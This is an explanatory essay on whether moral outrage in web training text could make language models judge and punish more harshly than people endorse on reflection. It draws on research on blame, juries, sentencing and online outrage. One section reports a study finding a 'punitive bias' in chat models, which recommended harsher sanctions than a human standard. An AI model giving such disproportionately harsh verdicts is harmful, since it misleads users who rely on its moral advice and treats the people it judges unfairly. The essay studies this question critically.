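# Does outrage in training text make language models judge and punish too harshly?

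## The claim and the four steps it depends on

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People ask these chatbots for moral verdicts, such as who was in the wrong in a quarrel or whether a colleague's conduct deserves a complaint. The models are trained mostly on text from the web, where people often condemn one another in public. Some researchers have suggested that the moral outrage in this text makes the models' verdicts too harsh. Moral outrage is anger and disgust at a perceived moral violation, usually with a wish to see the violator blamed or punished.

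### One act, three verdicts

Anna, an analyst, spends a month on a report. Her colleague Peter presents it to the directors as his own. Someone who knows neither of them can hear this story and ask how wrong the act was, how much blame Peter deserves, and what should happen to him.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. Suppose Peter knew exactly what he was doing, but a director recognized Anna's charts and corrected him immediately, so she lost nothing. The act is just as wrong, but Peter has little harm to answer for. Now suppose Peter opened the wrong file, took it for his own draft and never noticed, and Anna missed a promotion because of it. Few people would call this wrong in the way stealing is, but many would blame him for not checking. In either case, one listener may think an apology and a note to the directors are enough, while another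 wants him dismissed.

Psychologists ask these questions separately. Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, asked students "How wrong was the agent's behavior?" and "How much blame does the agent deserve?", each on a scale from 0 to 6. The first question is about an act and the second is about a person. According to Malle's review of the field, *Moral Judgments* (2021), a wrongness judgment marks an intentional act as violating a moral norm, while a blame judgment also depends on whether the person caused the harm, whether they meant to, what their reasons were and, if it was an accident, whether they could and should have prevented it. Gaboriaud and colleagues give the example of a neighbor who cheats on a tax return to pay for a daughter's education. Most people would call the cheating wrong, but some of them would still be lenient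 with the neighbor.

*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes experiments from 2008 by the psychologist Fiery Cushman. Participants judged how wrong an act was mainly by how much the agent wanted and expected harm, whether or not any harm followed. They gave the harm itself much more weight when judging blame and punishment. Later work reviewed in the same paper suggests two reasons for this. Observers infer from a severe harm that the person was more careless, and they also set stiffer penalties for severe harm when researchers hold perceived carelessness constant. Anna's lost promotion would count against Peter in both ways.

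Malle treats punishment as a sanction that rests on moral judgments, not as another such judgment. It covers everything from a reprimand to a prison sentence. A person can hold Peter fully to blame and still prefer that nobody punish him. The size of a penalty also doesn't follow directly from ratings of the act and the person. In *The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments* (Wheat and Goodwin, 2025), 238 participants judged wrongs ranging from theft to murder. How evil they found an offense helped predict the punishment they recommended, beyond their ratings of wrongness, blame and moral character.

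Wrongness and blame are less distinct in the data than in theory. Across the experiment by Gaboriaud and colleagues, with 144 students in the final sample, wrongness averaged 3.03 and blame 2.98, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The clearest difference was that whether the agent had caused the harm affected blame slightly more than wrongness. The same students answered both questions, in alternating blocks, and may have partly merged them. Wrongness and blame scores may therefore often move together, in people and perhaps in models, so the gap between either of them and punishment is more important to measure. A model could agree with people about how wrong Peter's act was and still recommend a much heavier punishment.

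### How a corpus becomes an assistant

Developers build a language model in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, then remove duplicates, filter out some harmful content and try to improve the balance of topics and sources. The resulting collection, called the corpus, is therefore only a selection of what is on the web.

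Pretraining comes next and is the largest stage. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training procedure then applies a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually followed. The penalty is close to zero when the model was confident and correct, and large when it was confident and wrong. After each batch of examples, the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus.

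The worry about outrage arises largely because training text records only the reactions people write down. Suppose a thousand people read about Peter on a web forum, fifty reply, and forty of those condemn him. A model that predicts such threads well will give a reply about an 80 percent probability of condemning him. The other 950 readers didn't care enough to reply, so their indifference doesn't affect that probability.

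Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and does not yet behave like an assistant. It will probably continue an angry thread with more anger, and it will continue the start of a court ruling with something like a ruling. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that continuing a forum discussion well requires simulating the people in it, including their goals and dispositions. On their account, a base model contains a large repertoire of characters.

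Post-training turns the base model into the assistant that people talk to. Developers train it further on example answers and on human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. According to Marks and colleagues, this stage selects one character from the repertoire, "the Assistant", and refines it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same idea but describes the usual result as a blend of whatever voices the corpus contained, only lightly anchored by post-training.

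If the assistant is a blend, the proportion of accusers in the corpus could directly affect its verdict on Peter. If post-training selects one helpful and thoughtful character, the accusers affect the verdict only to the extent that the character shares their traits.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Condemnation makes up a larger share of what training text contains about wrongdoing than of people's reactions to wrongdoing.
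2. Pretraining carries that balance over into the verdicts a model gives.
3. Post-training does not undo the effect.
4. The resulting verdicts are harsher than people's considered judgments, meaning the verdicts people give with full information, time and calm.

The conclusion is that outrage in training text makes language models judge and punish more harshly than people endorse on reflection. This combines a claim about what makes models harsh with a claim about how much harshness is too much, and it fails if any of its four premises is false. If condemnation is no more common in the corpus than among people at large, a surplus of outrage is not what makes a model harsh. If the surplus exists but pretraining does not turn it into verdicts, the model has only learned accurately how forums sound. If post-training removes the harshness, the problem remains only in base models, which few people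 use. And if people who had thought the matter over would be just as severe with Peter, the model is not too severe.

A measurement of harsh verdicts therefore cannot establish the claim by itself, since the harshness might have entered at another stage. The claim also requires all four steps to be true, so someone who gave each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, should give the claim about 24 percent.

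**Over-representation.** Whether outrage is over-represented in training text depends on what it is compared with. What people post may differ from what they feel, and both may differ from what they would say a week later. A corpus also contains novels, textbooks and advice columns, many of them written with patience toward wrongdoers. The premise would be doubtful if researchers sampled a real training corpus, after filtering, and found that condemnation was about as common in its responses to wrongdoing as among a representative group of people who heard of the same acts. Outsiders cannot run this check for many leading models because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers disclose little about their training data and do so inconsistently. Open corpora make it possible for some other models.

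**Transfer.** A model could reproduce outrage perfectly in a forum thread and show none of it when a user asks for advice, because training rewards predictions that fit the setting. The most direct evidence against transfer would be that two models reach the same verdicts when their training texts differ only in the amount of condemnation. Roughly similar experiments are feasible. Minder and colleagues pretrained models of 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 500 billion pieces of text. They varied whether and when during pretraining the models saw short moral reflections on the documents, gave every version identical post-training, and then compared the models' choices in moral dilemmas. The reflections followed a written set of principles and had nothing to do with outrage, so the study's design is more relevant here than its results. *Story Imprinting* (2026)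 gives some reason to think transfer is possible in principle. It describes how traits of human characters in stories can pass to the assistant, although the model saw those stories during fine-tuning, a smaller round of extra training.

**Persistence.** The natural way to test this step is to compare a base model with the assistant that developers made from it. A harsh base model and a mild assistant would count against the premise. It would be worse for the argument as a whole if only the assistant were harsh, since the harshness would then have come from post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, whose base versions are publicly available, to investigate which training stage certain traits of the assistant come from.

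Base models complicate the comparison because they do not reliably answer questions. The researchers therefore supplied openings such as "My job is to" and studied how the models completed them. A test of harshness would also need openings, perhaps "What should happen to Peter is", and the wording of each would suggest a certain kind of speaker. A result that held for only one opening would be weak evidence about the model in general.

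**Excess.** The premise that assistants judge too harshly would fail if their verdicts matched people's considered judgments or were milder. An ordinary survey is an imperfect measure of those judgments because it may record first reactions. Kupfer and colleagues report, for example, that people judge accidental harms more harshly when their attention is strained. If survey respondents are harsher than they would be on reflection, a model that agrees with them exactly is still too harsh. Wrongness, blame and punishment also need separate comparisons, for the reasons Peter's case showed.

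### Where the suggestion comes from

The idea that training data can make a model too harsh is older than the claim about outrage. SciTechDaily, a science news site, covered research from MIT and other institutions on models that decide whether something breaks a rule, such as a ban on toxic posts. The researchers found that these models often judged more harshly than humans when the people who labeled the training examples had not been asked explicitly whether each one broke the rule. That explanation concerns labels for a narrow task rather than angry text in a general corpus, and correcting the labels would address the harshness.

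The version of the claim about outrage appears in *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which compares models with human raters on everyday norm violations, such as a coworker taking credit for another person's work. The paper reports a punitive bias, meaning a systematic tendency to expect or recommend harsher sanctions than a stated human standard. Its discussion lists three possible causes: training corpora that "overrepresent moral outrage relative to everyday restraint", post-training that rewards decisive answers, and safety policies that push models toward open condemnation. Either of the last two could produce harsh verdicts even if the corpus had no surplus of outrage.

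Rai and colleagues offer the list as conjecture and did not test it. They compared only models that had already been through post-training, and they say it is an open question whether the bias began in pretraining or post-training.

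## Proportionate punishment and what people endorse on reflection

A model's verdict can only be too harsh relative to some other verdict. The natural standard is a proportionate verdict, in which the severity of the punishment fits the seriousness of the wrong. But people agree much more about one part of that fit than about the other, and their judgments change with the conditions under which they make them.

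### Ranking wrongs and setting the level

Philosophers distinguish ordinal from cardinal proportionality. Punishments are ordinally proportionate when worse crimes get heavier penalties and equally bad crimes get equal ones, so murderers get more than robbers and robbers get more than shoplifters. They are cardinally proportionate when the severity of each penalty fits the crime, so a shoplifter's penalty is neither trivial nor cruel. A court that doubled all its sentences would keep their order but change their severity. A language model could likewise rank a hundred wrongs exactly as people do and recommend twice the punishment people would for each.

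People largely agree on how to rank crimes by blameworthiness, at least when the crimes are familiar. Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, report that intuitions about physical aggression, taking things without consent and deception in transactions are much the same across demographic groups and cultures. People don't agree in the same way on the specific sentence for each case, as Robinson explains in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*. He argues that the ranking still partly determines how severe each punishment should be, because people can distinguish only a limited number of punishment levels, and ranking many different cases across those levels puts each case at a particular one.

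That argument takes the lightest and heaviest punishments as given. Suppose two countries rank crimes identically and space their sentences evenly, but the longest sentence is 20 years in one and 60 in the other. A crime halfway up the ranking gets 10 years in the first country and 30 in the second.

Critics doubt that even the order is so widely shared. In *A Core of Agreement*, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) accept that people everywhere judge wrongdoing with largely the same mental mechanisms, but hold that the resulting evaluations vary significantly between cultural groups. They argue that the agreement partly reflects a method designed to leave out the contested aspects of offenses. Two people who both rank theft below robbery may still disagree about a man who shoots a burglar. There is less dispute that people differ on the level. A skeptic quoted by Jones, Robinson and Kurzban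 (2007) in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* allows for some agreement on the relative harm of crimes, but sees great variation in how people perceive its absolute size.

In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) had 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, each judge ten lawsuits brought by injured customers against companies. The company had already paid $200,000 in compensation, and the remaining question was punitive damages, the extra money a court makes a defendant pay as punishment. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, from 0 to 6. Another rated how severely it should be punished, also from 0 to 6, and a third set the damages in dollars.

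The researchers then simulated juries by drawing twelve answers at random and taking the median as the verdict. They drew a new jury for each of the 28 versions of the cases, repeated this many times, and checked how well one round of verdicts matched another. The typical correlation between rounds, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.87 for outrage ratings and 0.89 for punishment ratings, but 0.42 for dollar awards. In the case with the highest punishment rating, the middle 95 percent of simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million, with a median of $2 million. Exxon paid for the study, and large companies benefit from limits on punitive damages.

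People can agree on how cases rank and still differ in how severely they would punish them. In this study, men and women ranked the cases almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, but women's punishment ratings were on average 0.37 points higher.

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the erratic dollar awards to a problem also seen in perception experiments. When people rate the loudness of sounds without a reference sound or a maximum rating, they give very different numbers to the same sound. Dollar awards also have no upper limit, and jurors have no standard for what counts as a moderate award. Prison terms are hard to choose for much the same reason if someone doesn't know the usual sentence.

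The 0-to-6 ratings hide this disagreement because each participant decides privately what an extremely severe punishment would involve. *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, reports a later experiment with mock juries that actually met. Among the juries that chose 4 on a scale from 0 to 8, a point labeled "substantial" punishment, a tenth awarded $200,000 or less and another tenth awarded $5 million or more.

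Researchers who compare models with people face the same choice of scale. Ratings mostly test whether a model ranks cases in the right order. To test whether its punishments are also the right size, researchers have to ask for years in prison, money or some other concrete sanction, and people's own answers on those scales vary widely. If a model awarded $10 million in the most serious of the Texas cases, its award would be five times the human median but still within the range of ordinary juries.

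### What people punish for

Most people decide how severely to punish by how bad the act seems to them, and give little weight to what the punishment will achieve. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) separated two aims that usually lead to similar sentences. One is desert, or giving offenders the punishment they have earned, and the other is deterrence, or setting a penalty that would stop others from committing the same offence. Only deterrence calls for a heavier penalty when offenders rarely get caught, because the threat would otherwise be too weak.

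The researchers gave 336 Princeton students one story each. To vary how much punishment the offender deserved, they changed the offense from embezzlement to the illegal dumping of toxic waste, or changed the embezzler's motive from helping underpaid workers overseas to paying for gambling and a lavish life. To vary the facts relevant to deterrence, they changed how easily the authorities could detect the crime, or how much publicity the sentence would get. On a scale from 1 to 7, students recommended an average severity of about 4.1 for the less deserving offenders and 5.4 for the more deserving ones. The facts relevant to deterrence moved the averages by about a tenth of a point, which was not statistically significant.

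Students also rated how serious the crime was and how much it outraged them. Statistically, these two ratings accounted for the whole effect of desert on punishment, and outrage was the stronger predictor. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since the students gave the ratings after choosing a punishment and may have adjusted their reported outrage to fit. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, found a similar pattern when they varied how likely the offender was to reoffend. Sentences rose with the seriousness of the offense but did not change with the risk of reoffending.

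Many people, though, state principles that differ from how they punish. In another experiment by Carlsmith and colleagues, with 351 participants, people strongly favored deterrence as a theory but sentenced according to what the offender deserved. Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found the same discrepancy in nationally representative samples, where people supported laws built on deterrence in the abstract but rejected what those laws led to.

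*Punishment after Life* (2024) examines an extreme case of this. In the study, 130 undergraduates sentenced a 50-year-old man who had tried to murder two children. Some could choose a term between 10 and 50 years, and others between 60 and 100 years, which meant he would be at least 110 when released. The second group reduced these impossible terms for mitigating facts, such as regret or a brain injury, much as the first group reduced terms he could actually serve. Extra years in the higher range could not protect anyone or frighten him more, so the students were apparently using the number to express how bad the crime was.

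These results make it harder to identify a person's considered judgment. If someone endorses deterrence but sentences according to what offenders deserve, a model can't agree with both the principle and the sentences. On reflection, that person might give up the principle or change the sentences, and the experiments don't show which.

People can notice such conflicts by seeing cases side by side. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, argues that people who punish according to their outrage produce patterns of sentences that they would reject if they saw them together. The Texas experiment is a small example. Each participant first judged one case alone, and cases judged alone tended to be rated nearer the middle of the scale. Comparison therefore corrects verdicts in both directions, lowering them for minor wrongs and raising them for grave ones.

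### Does reflection soften punishment?

Experiments on reflection usually change one thing at a time, such as people's anger or how much they know about a case, and not all of these changes lead to milder punishments.

Anger at one person can affect how harshly people punish another. In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed participants either a video clip that made them angry or a neutral one, then had them judge responsibility in what seemed to be a separate study. Some participants were anonymous and others were accountable for their answers. According to Carlsmith and colleagues, anger from the clip predicted how harshly people punished in the unrelated cases, and the effect depended on accountability.

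In a follow-up, the researchers also told viewers what had happened to the wrongdoer in the clip. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's summary, viewers who heard that the wrongdoer had escaped punishment were more punitive toward the people in the next task, while those who heard that justice had been done were more evenhanded. The clip had made both groups equally angry. On reflection, hardly anyone would defend punishing one person for what another got away with, so this part of people's harshness is an error by their own standards. The experiments provide less evidence about anger at the act being judged. That anger may be a fair response, in which case calming down might remove something the judgment needed.

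It seems that people who know a case well can still be quite lenient. *Alternative punishments* (Mott and Solomon, 2024) describes a survey by James Gwin, a federal judge, of 261 jurors in 22 real criminal trials. The jurors, who had heard the evidence, recommended prison terms averaging 65 months. The judges in those cases imposed 125 months on average, and the minimum in the federal sentencing guidelines averaged 138.

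The gap between jurors' recommendations and the guidelines varied widely by case. In one trial for distributing child pornography, jurors recommended an average of 14.5 months where the guideline minimum was 262. In a heroin conspiracy case, jurors recommended 19.4 years where the guideline maximum was 10. Gwin's survey also doesn't measure how much the evidence affected these recommendations, because nobody asked the same jurors for a sentence before the trial, when they knew only the charge.

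The available punishments also affect how much prison time people impose. Mott and Solomon had 237 laypeople sentence someone for one of four federal crimes: possessing drugs with intent to distribute them, wire fraud, bank robbery, or taking part in a drug conspiracy while carrying a gun. Some participants could set only a prison term. Others could combine prison with a fine, forfeiture of property, community service or supervised release, in which a probation officer monitors the person after prison. The second group set significantly shorter prison terms.

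This group wanted less prison, but perhaps not much less punishment. They replaced prison with supervised release almost year for year, and they set far larger fines and more community service than federal judges do in similar cases. A survey that offers only prison terms will record a wish for some sanction as a wish for prison, and a test that gives a language model only those options would have the same flaw.

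Discussing a case seems like a way to reflect on it, but in the mock-jury experiment by Schkade and colleagues, discussion made punishments more extreme. The researchers recruited 3,048 residents of Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 juries, nearly all with six members. Each participant watched a video of a case, read a written version and privately recorded a verdict. The jury then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. Each jury did this twice, once for a punishment rating from 0 to 8 and once for a sum in dollars.

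On the rating scale, discussion made mild verdicts milder and severe ones more severe. For a shopper who fell when an escalator stopped suddenly, the average rating fell from 1.36 among individuals to 1.13 among juries. For a seaman injured by molten sulphur when its container failed, the average rose from 5.52 to 5.83. Across all fifteen cases, the average changed little, from 3.77 to 3.90.

The effect on dollar awards was much larger and mostly upward. Awards can't fall below zero, and the median in the escalator case was already zero. In the sulphur case the median rose from $1.5 million among individuals to $10 million among juries. Sunstein reports that in 27 percent of cases the jury's award equaled or exceeded the highest sum any of its members had favored beforehand. One jury whose members had started between $200,000 and $10 million agreed on $50 million.

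Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, call this rise in awards the severity shift. They attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that once a group agrees that a company deserves punishment, it is easier to argue for a larger sum than a smaller one.

Discussion strengthened whatever leaning a jury already had, which suggests a mechanical effect more than better reasoning, though Schkade and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out better reasoning without an independent theory of what the awards should be. Half an hour of negotiation under pressure to agree is also different from calm thought, so the severity shift is poor evidence that people become harsher when they reflect alone. It does show that further deliberation doesn't always bring more mercy. Public comment threads are discussions too, so there is some reason to expect verdicts there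 to drift away from what the participants would have said on their own.

### Judges compared with the public

Court practice is a possible source of considered judgments, because professional judges have seen hundreds of cases and know the usual penalties. But whether judges are harsher than the public seems to depend on the country and the crime. In Gwin's American trials, judges were almost twice as severe as the jurors, while in Japan judges are more lenient than the public.

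Watamura, Wakebe and Ioku (2022), in *A comparison of sentencing decisions and their justification*, gave 48 judges and 199 laypeople the same account of a murder. A man who had lost a great deal of money on a property investment stabbed the person who had talked him into it and was pressing him to invest more. The account included the prosecutor's request for 16 years in prison. The judges chose significantly shorter terms than the laypeople. When participants divided 100 points among four purposes of punishment, both groups gave the most to retribution, so the judges' leniency does not seem to come from caring less about what offenders deserve.

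An earlier Japanese study used descriptions of only about 200 words. For one type of murder, committed out of greed or resentment by someone with a previous conviction, laypeople's prison terms averaged 12.6 years and judges' averaged 11.9. These averages understate the difference because they omit everyone who chose a heavier penalty. Among laypeople, 18.9 percent chose life imprisonment and 7.3 percent chose death, while 0.9 percent of judges chose life imprisonment and none chose death. The judges' prison terms also varied about half as much as the laypeople's.

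Watamura and colleagues suspected that laypeople given a short description of a murder imagine the kind that makes the news. So they supplied nearly everything a court would know, and the laypeople were still harsher than the judges. This is some evidence against the hope that knowing the full facts would bring the public into line with the courts. But the study used only one murder case, and the researchers found the judges through a survey company's records of its members' occupations.

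Court practice is also shaped by more than people's considered views. American federal judges must calculate a recommended prison range in every case, and statutes set minimum terms for some crimes. Japanese judges start from the average sentence in similar past cases. Judges in either system may impose sentences they would not have chosen freely.

### When small punishments add up

Theories of proportionality usually describe a single punisher, such as a court, that decides the whole penalty. In a pile-on, many people publicly condemn one person for the same act within a short time, and nobody decides how much punishment that person receives in total.

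Suppose a woman posts a cruel joke for which she deserves 10 units of punishment, where a unit might be an hour of embarrassment. Five hundred strangers each post one short rebuke, and each rebuke adds 0.2 units of punishment. She receives 500 × 0.2 = 100 units, ten times what she deserves, though each commenter imposes only a fiftieth of the deserved amount. The fiftieth comment brings the total to 10 units, but the person writing the fifty-first sees no difference between that comment and the one before. To keep the total at 10 units, each of the 500 would have to impose only 0.02 units, which would require knowing in advance how many others would join in.

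The example assumes that each rebuke does equal harm, but the four-hundredth may hurt much less than the first. If the total grew only with the square root of the number of comments, 500 rebukes would come to about 4.5 units and the woman would be punished lightly. But a crowd can also cause harm that no single comment would. Stanford News' *When moral outrage goes viral, it can come across as bullying* describes a woman who tweeted in 2013 that she couldn't get AIDS in Africa because she was white. She said she had meant it as a joke. The tweet spread and reached the news, and her employer fired her, a penalty that some of her critics may never have wanted.

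The article covers six experiments by the psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin, with 3,377 participants. In one of them, participants saw a real photograph in which a charity worker made an obscene gesture and pretended to shout beside a sign reading "Silence and Respect" at Arlington National Cemetery. Participants approved of a single comment condemning her, but thought worse of its writer when many others echoed it. Sawaoka and Monin call this the paradox of viral outrage. They attribute it to sympathy for the offender, which grew as more people joined in.

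The effect held when the offender was an up-and-coming comedian, and even when it was a white supremacist, for whom participants had less sympathy. As Sawaoka told Stanford News, "A collection of individually praiseworthy actions may cumulatively result in an unjust outcome." The experiments measured what participants thought of the commenters, so they don't show how much punishment participants considered right. They do suggest that onlookers take some account of the total criticism, even though each commenter acts alone.

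People who set a punishment themselves may be less inclined to consider how much the offender has already suffered. Mott and Solomon describe a 2012 experiment in which participants sentenced an offender and then learned that a neck injury had since left him paralyzed. Only 13 percent shortened the sentence for the most serious offense, and 45 percent did so for the least serious. The comparison is loose because the injury was an accident, not a punishment, but the result makes it doubtful that commenters would hold back merely because they knew how much the target had already suffered.

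In a language model's training text, a pile-on is 500 comments, most of them mild. A model that had learned to write the typical comment would deliver 0.2 units, which is not excessive. Its verdicts would become too harsh if the number of rebukes led it to treat the joke as a more serious wrong than it was, or if it learned to predict dismissal as the normal penalty for such a joke.

### Four standards for "too harsh"

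The same recommended punishment can be too harsh or too mild, depending on which human verdict we compare it with. Suppose a model recommends 12 units of punishment for the woman who made the cruel joke. The table compares that recommendation with four possible standards. All the numbers are invented.

| Standard | Punishment for the joke | The model's 12 units are |
|---|---|---|
| First reactions: what people say at once | 15 | somewhat too mild |
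| Considered judgments: what people say on reflection | 10 | somewhat too harsh |
| Court practice: what judges impose for comparable wrongs | 6 | twice too harsh |
| The sum of a crowd's reactions: what the target actually suffers | 100 | far too mild |

First reactions are the easiest to collect, since an ordinary online survey is enough. If a model is compared with them, "too harsh" means harsher than people are in the moment, including any anger they brought from elsewhere. This standard suits a developer who wants a model to predict how the public will respond to a scandal. It is less suitable for a model that gives advice, because people often ask for advice when they distrust their own first reaction.

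If court practice is the standard, "too harsh" means harsher than the courts. Courts publish many verdicts in years and money, so one can test how severe a model's punishments are as well as how it ranks cases. But no court would sentence Peter for presenting Anna's report as his own, and the result depends on which courts one picks. In Gwin's 22 trials, a model that recommended an average of 95 months would have been 30 months harsher than the jurors and 30 months more lenient than the judges.

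The crowd's total is a strange standard, because nobody in the crowd chose it and few people would defend it. Almost any single verdict looks lenient by comparison. Someone who says that chatbots are at least kinder than the internet may be using this standard without noticing, by comparing one answer from a model with everything that five hundred people wrote.

The claim that outrage makes models too harsh needs to be tested against people's considered judgments, which are the hardest standard to obtain. A researcher could ask the same people twice, first when they read a headline and again some days later with the full facts. The second time, they would compare several cases, choose from a wide range of sanctions and write down their reasons privately, so that a group couldn't sway them. Even then, some people would probably still endorse deterrence but choose sentences based on what the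 offender deserves. Their judgments would not provide a single level of punishment for deciding whether a model's verdict was too harsh.

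## Outrage online: what is expressed, what is felt and what is amplified

The argument's first premise is that condemnation makes up a larger share of what people write about wrongdoing than of their reactions to it. Most of the evidence comes from social media, where researchers have studied three kinds of outrage. Felt outrage is the anger and disgust people have when they learn of a wrong. Written outrage is the anger and disgust they express in posts. Displayed outrage is what others see after a platform chooses which posts to show them.

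Suppose the thousand people who read about Peter on a forum have an average anger of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The fifty who reply average 4, but their comments sound like a 6. The forum puts the most popular comments at the top, and those sound like an 8. With these invented numbers, a visitor who reads only the top of the thread could think people are four times as angry as they are.

A training corpus contains the outrage that people write. A post that a million people saw may appear in it once, just like a post that nobody saw. Amplifying outrage therefore affects the corpus mostly indirectly, by influencing what people write next and which posts they copy or quote.

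### Likes and local norms

People can learn to express outrage because others reward it or because the people around them do it. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations on Twitter (now X) in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*.

To recognize outrage in millions of tweets, the researchers first trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets labeled by human raters. The raters counted a tweet as outraged if the writer was responding to a perceived moral violation with feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt, and was blaming someone, holding them responsible or wanting them punished. The classifier matched the raters' labels 75 percent of the time.

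The 26,000 tweets came from five controversies that had caused widespread outrage, but many of the tweets expressed none. Raters found outrage in 52 percent of the tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court and in 20 percent of those about a passenger's forcible removal from an overbooked United Airlines plane.

The researchers then collected the tweet histories of 7,331 users, a total of 12.7 million tweets. Half had tweeted about Kavanaugh, and the other half, who were less political, had tweeted about United. For each day, they compared how much outrage a user expressed with the likes and shares the user's outraged tweets had received the day before. They adjusted for how often the user tweeted, how many followers the user had and how well the user's other tweets did. When likes and shares for outrage doubled, users expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next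 day. Someone who would otherwise have written 50 outraged tweets would write about 51.

Brady and colleagues point out that small effects can add up over time and across a network. But the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already adjusted to their audience, so it probably doesn't keep adding up at the same rate.

Users also expressed more outrage when the people they followed and the people who followed them were more politically extreme. This held whatever the user's own politics. It could mean that people copy the norms around them, but outraged people may also seek out politically extreme people.

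Two experiments with 120 people each dealt with that problem by randomly assigning participants to a network. Participants scrolled through 12 political tweets from a group they were told to treat as their new network. Some saw a feed in which nine of the tweets expressed outrage, and the others saw a feed in which none did. All of them then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet on the same topic, and could earn a bonus by collecting likes. On the first choice, before anyone had received a like, people who had seen the outraged feed favored the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen the neutral feed favored the neutral tweet.

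In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more often as they went along. In the second, the likes went to whichever kind of tweet was normal in the network. People in neutral networks learned to post neutral tweets at least as readily as people in outraged networks learned to post outraged ones. So likes don't favor outrage by themselves, and people learn from them to write whatever their audience rewards, including restraint.

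Brady and colleagues measured the outrage people expressed but could not measure how much they felt. Participants in the experiments chose ready-made tweets to earn money, which they could do without being angry. If people on real platforms express outrage without feeling it, written outrage could rise while felt outrage stays the same.

### The price of condemning a stranger

Confronting a wrongdoer in person takes effort and can lead to a fight. Everyone benefits when somebody enforces a norm, but each person would rather leave it to someone else. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) argue in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* that social media remove much of the effort and risk. A comment takes a few seconds to write, and its target can't respond with physical violence on the spot. Third-party punishment, meaning punishment by an observer whom the wrong did not harm, should therefore be more common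 online. They use this to explain online firestorms, in which large numbers of people suddenly attack a person or an organization.

They tested the idea on 532,197 comments from 1,612 petitions on a German website. About 21 percent of the comments contained at least one term from a list of 1,481 insults, swearwords and expressions of disgust. They compare this with an earlier finding that at most 4 percent of bystanders respond aggressively to everyday misbehavior offline. The comparison is loose, because the commenters had chosen to sign a petition about something they cared about, while bystanders come across misbehavior by chance.

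Commenters on this site could hide their names from the public. Those who showed their names were slightly more aggressive, by roughly 2 percent on the researchers' scale, contrary to the common assumption that anonymity makes commenters more aggressive. Rost and colleagues think this is because these commenters saw themselves as defending a norm and had nothing to be ashamed of. If so, much of this aggressive text is sincere moral judgment rather than trolling.

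Only 4 percent of the petitions targeted an individual. The others targeted governments, companies and other organizations, which most people feel freer to insult. Comments on the petitions against individuals were, if anything, a little more aggressive. But the study is mainly evidence about how people condemn institutions, and a pile-on against someone like Peter may work differently.

### How readers misjudge anger

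Readers have to judge a writer's anger from the words, and they tend to overestimate it. In a 2023 study, William Brady and other researchers asked people who had posted on social media how outraged they were, and asked observers to judge the writers' outrage from the posts. The observers saw more outrage than the writers reported. In *Amplification of emotion on social media*, a commentary on the study, Goldenberg and Willer (2023) say that this overestimate adds to the exaggeration already present in what people write. Readers who overestimate each writer's anger then overestimate the anger of the group as a whole.

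Overestimating other people's anger can affect what readers consider normal. Some participants saw a feed of posts in which observers had strongly overestimated the outrage. They judged their network to be more outraged and more politically extreme than other participants did, and they considered outrage more socially appropriate. If people write what they think is normal, this misjudgment could lead them to express more outrage in their writing.

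Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that an error had duplicated some observations in three of the five studies. All the reported effects held after he corrected it. This confirms the calculations but doesn't test the effects with new participants. Some of the gap between the outrage readers perceived and the outrage writers reported might also come from writers who didn't want to admit how angry they were.

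A language model learns from the same words that misled the observers, and its training text rarely includes the writers' own reports of how they felt, which could correct the mistake. The text may also include replies from people who thought a mildly annoyed post was furious and answered it as if it were.

### What feeds put in front of people

Many platforms rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, for example by liking them, replying or pausing to read. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of ranking on Twitter with a feed of the newest tweets from accounts a person followed. In February 2023, 806 American users rated the first ten tweets from each feed, mixed in random order.

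Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (the typical spread of the ratings) overall and by 0.75 for political tweets. They also made readers angrier, but the increase on this measure was smaller, at 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.37 for political tweets.

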